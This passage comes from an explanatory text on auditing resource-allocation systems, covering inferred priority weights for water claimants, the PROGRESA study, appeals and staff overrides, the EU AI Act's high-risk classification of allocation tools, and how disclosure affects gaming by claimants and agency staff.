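An auditor can also start from the shares an agency actually awarded and calculate the weights that would have produced them. Suppose the claims on the river are 40, 60 and 80, and the system awards the town 30 units, the community 20 and the irrigators 50. Assume that the system maximises a sum of logarithms in which each claimant counts in proportion to its claim $c_i$ and an unknown weight $w_i$:

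$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i\,c_i \log x_i \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i x_i = 100.$$

As with the earlier logarithmic objectives, the score is highest when an extra unit would add the same amount for every claimant, which here means that $w_i c_i / x_i$ is equal for all. The weights are therefore proportional to $x_i/c_i$, the fraction of each claim that the system met:

$$\frac{30}{40} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{20}{60} = 0.33, \qquad \frac{50}{80} = 0.63.$$

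Each unit the community claims counts less than half as much as a unit the town claims. If nobody declared such a preference, the agency needs to explain the difference.

The weights that an award implies depend on the assumed objective. The next table shows them for the same award under four objectives, with the town's weight set to 1.

| Assumed objective | Weight is proportional to | Town | Community | Irrigators |
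|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms, counted by claim | $x/c$ | 1 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Logarithms, one per claimant | $x$ | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| A stronger preference for the worst-off ($\alpha = 2$), counted by claim | $(x/c)^2$ | 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Smallest sum of squared shortfalls | $1/(c-x)$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The community comes last under all four objectives, so that finding is fairly secure. The irrigators count for more than the town under one objective but only a third as much under another, so the auditor should not draw a conclusion about which of the two the system favors.

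Some set of weights will fit any single award in which everyone gets part of their claim, so a perfect fit for one year is no evidence that the agency has consistent priorities. Inferred weights that stay similar over several years are much stronger evidence. The auditor also has to rule out physical limits. If the community's canal can carry only 20 units, the community could not have received more than 20, however much its claim counted.

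### What a Mexican aid programme valued

A group may rank high because its members gain more from help, or because the system gives their gains more weight. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, separated these explanations for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time.

The programme ranked households by a poverty score. For its evaluation, administrators chose 320 of 506 villages at random to start in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. By comparing the two sets of villages, the researchers estimated how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then modelled the value of helping household $i$ as

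$$\Delta S_i = w_i\Bigl(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\Bigr),$$

where $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the household's estimated gain in outcome $j$, $b_j$ is the value of that outcome, $a$ is the value of giving help whatever its measured effect, and $w_i$ is the weight for that kind of household. Finally, they searched for the values that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households. The table converts their published logarithms into percentages.

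| Household characteristic | Change in weight if gains are ignored | Change in weight with gains included |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +83% | −16% |
| Twice the income | −15% | −12% |
| One more member | +12% | +11% |
| Head completed middle school | −63% | −52% |

Indigenous households gained much more from the programme than otherwise similar households, so their much higher ranking was not in itself evidence of favouritism. Once the researchers accounted for the larger gains, the ranking implied no extra weight for indigenous households and, if anything, a slightly lower one. An earlier version of the study, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), used a different statistical method and put their weight about 12% lower. It also found that a revised score from 2003 gave richer households more weight than the original had, so an agency could use the method to check how a revision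 changes these weights.

The inferred weights describe the policy rather than what officials intended, since officials may have held different beliefs about who would benefit. The weights also depend on which characteristics the analyst includes. If a policy is racially biased and the analyst leaves race out, the bias can look like a preference about income. The method assumes that any outcome left out either did not change or had no value. The full version also needs a characteristic that affects how much people gain but that the policy has no reason to favour, such as the mix of boys and girls in a household.

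A water agency usually can't assign shortages at random, so it would have to estimate gains from crop trials or past droughts. Errors in those estimates would distort the weights the audit infers. If the agency overlooks the value of fishing and ceremonies to the older community, the community's water will seem to bring little benefit. The audit will then infer too high a weight for the community, making the system look generous to it.

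### Reasons, appeals and overrides

Each claimant needs a written explanation of its share that includes the recorded claim, the evidence for it and the calculation, because a single family or farm can't use statistics to check whether its own share is correct. If the community learned from a notice that the register lists its current use instead of the amount it has a right to, it would know which figure to dispute.

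Claimants should be able to appeal on their own, which applicants for housing in San Francisco can't do. If an agency hands out all 100 of its units, it can increase the share of a claimant who wins an appeal only by cutting someone else's. It could avoid this by holding back two or three units until the appeal deadline, though initial shares would be slightly smaller. The agency should also publish how often each group appeals and wins, while remembering that people who distrust it may not appeal.

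When staff override the system, they should record its recommendation, their decision and the reason. The stage-by-stage comparison should include overrides, because staff may mostly move one group up the list even when the score is neutral. A low override rate may mean that staff agree with the system or that they are too busy to question it. An agency can find out by including a few deliberately wrong recommendations in staff training exercises and counting how many of them staff catch.

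The rule also needs a revision date. The detailed Colorado guidelines cover only 2027 and 2028, so the government will have to review them. Without such a date, whoever benefits from the current rule can keep it in place by delaying any revision. The agency should publish the audit well before the revision so claimants can use it.

### How far the European AI Act reaches

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk and include risk management, human oversight and checks for bias that could lead to discrimination. The European Parliament and Council postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses most relevant to allocation, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

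The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems the category covers. The last row of this table is an inference from the Act's closed list of uses.

| What the AI system does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Ranks people for social housing | Yes |
| Decides who qualifies for public help with water or energy costs | Yes |
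| Monitors pressure in drinking-water pipes | Yes, if the state has designated the operator as critical |
| Detects grid anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Yes, on the same condition |
| Forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Divides a river among farms, or zones land | Apparently not |

The Act protects a person who applies for help with a water bill much more than a village that depends on a share of the river. For water and electricity, it covers only components that protect people or property from physical harm. The draft explicitly excludes systems that only optimise cost or efficiency, and the water category covers drinking water and wastewater but not irrigation.

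Load shedding is a difficult case. The draft's electricity examples don't include a program that chooses which neighbourhoods lose power. A regulator could argue that such a program helps protect the grid from collapse, but an operator could reply that it only optimises cuts that other equipment carries out.

The rules are clearer for public benefits. A housing score stays in the high-risk category even if a caseworker makes the final decision, so an agency can't avoid the duties by calling the score advice. Tools that only translate or summarise documents for a caseworker to check can be exempt.

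The guidelines are not law. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald, high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A city could therefore use its current housing score for more than three years without meeting those duties. A private operator could keep its exemption by leaving an old design unchanged, which discourages the regular revision that a sharing rule needs.

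Organisations must already support AI literacy among staff who operate these systems, and data-protection law still governs personal data. Ordinary administrative law can do more than either. The Dutch tribunal found that the grid regulator had not given adequate reasons for its priority list, which officials had written without AI.

### Does disclosure invite gaming?

Agencies often object that people will exploit a rule once they can read it, and they are partly right. If a fourth emergency visit earns a point, someone with three has a reason to make another. Similarly, a water district that knows how the rule treats large claims may inflate its claims.

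But secrecy protects a rule less than it seems to. Lawyers, consultants and caseworkers who handle many claims can work out much of the rule from the results, which leaves people who apply alone at a disadvantage. Secrecy also does little to stop people from gaming a rule by changing their behaviour instead of lying. Under Idaho's demand formula, for example, a canal company can protect its future supply by continuing to divert more water than its crops need. The remedy is to change the formula, and outsiders could identify the problem only because the state had published the formula.

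An agency can publish the sharing rule, the weights and the results for each group while withholding details that would mainly help people cheat, such as which meters inspectors will visit next. It can also rely more on evidence that is hard to fake. Using AI to catch cheating raises the same problems as using it to allocate resources. The European Commission's draft classifies a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, because a flag can delay or block help even when a person makes the final decision.

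Agency staff can also game an audit if they know exactly which groups and test cases the auditor will check. They can adjust the system until it passes and leave other groups no better off. The auditor should choose some of the tests only after the agency can no longer change the version under review.
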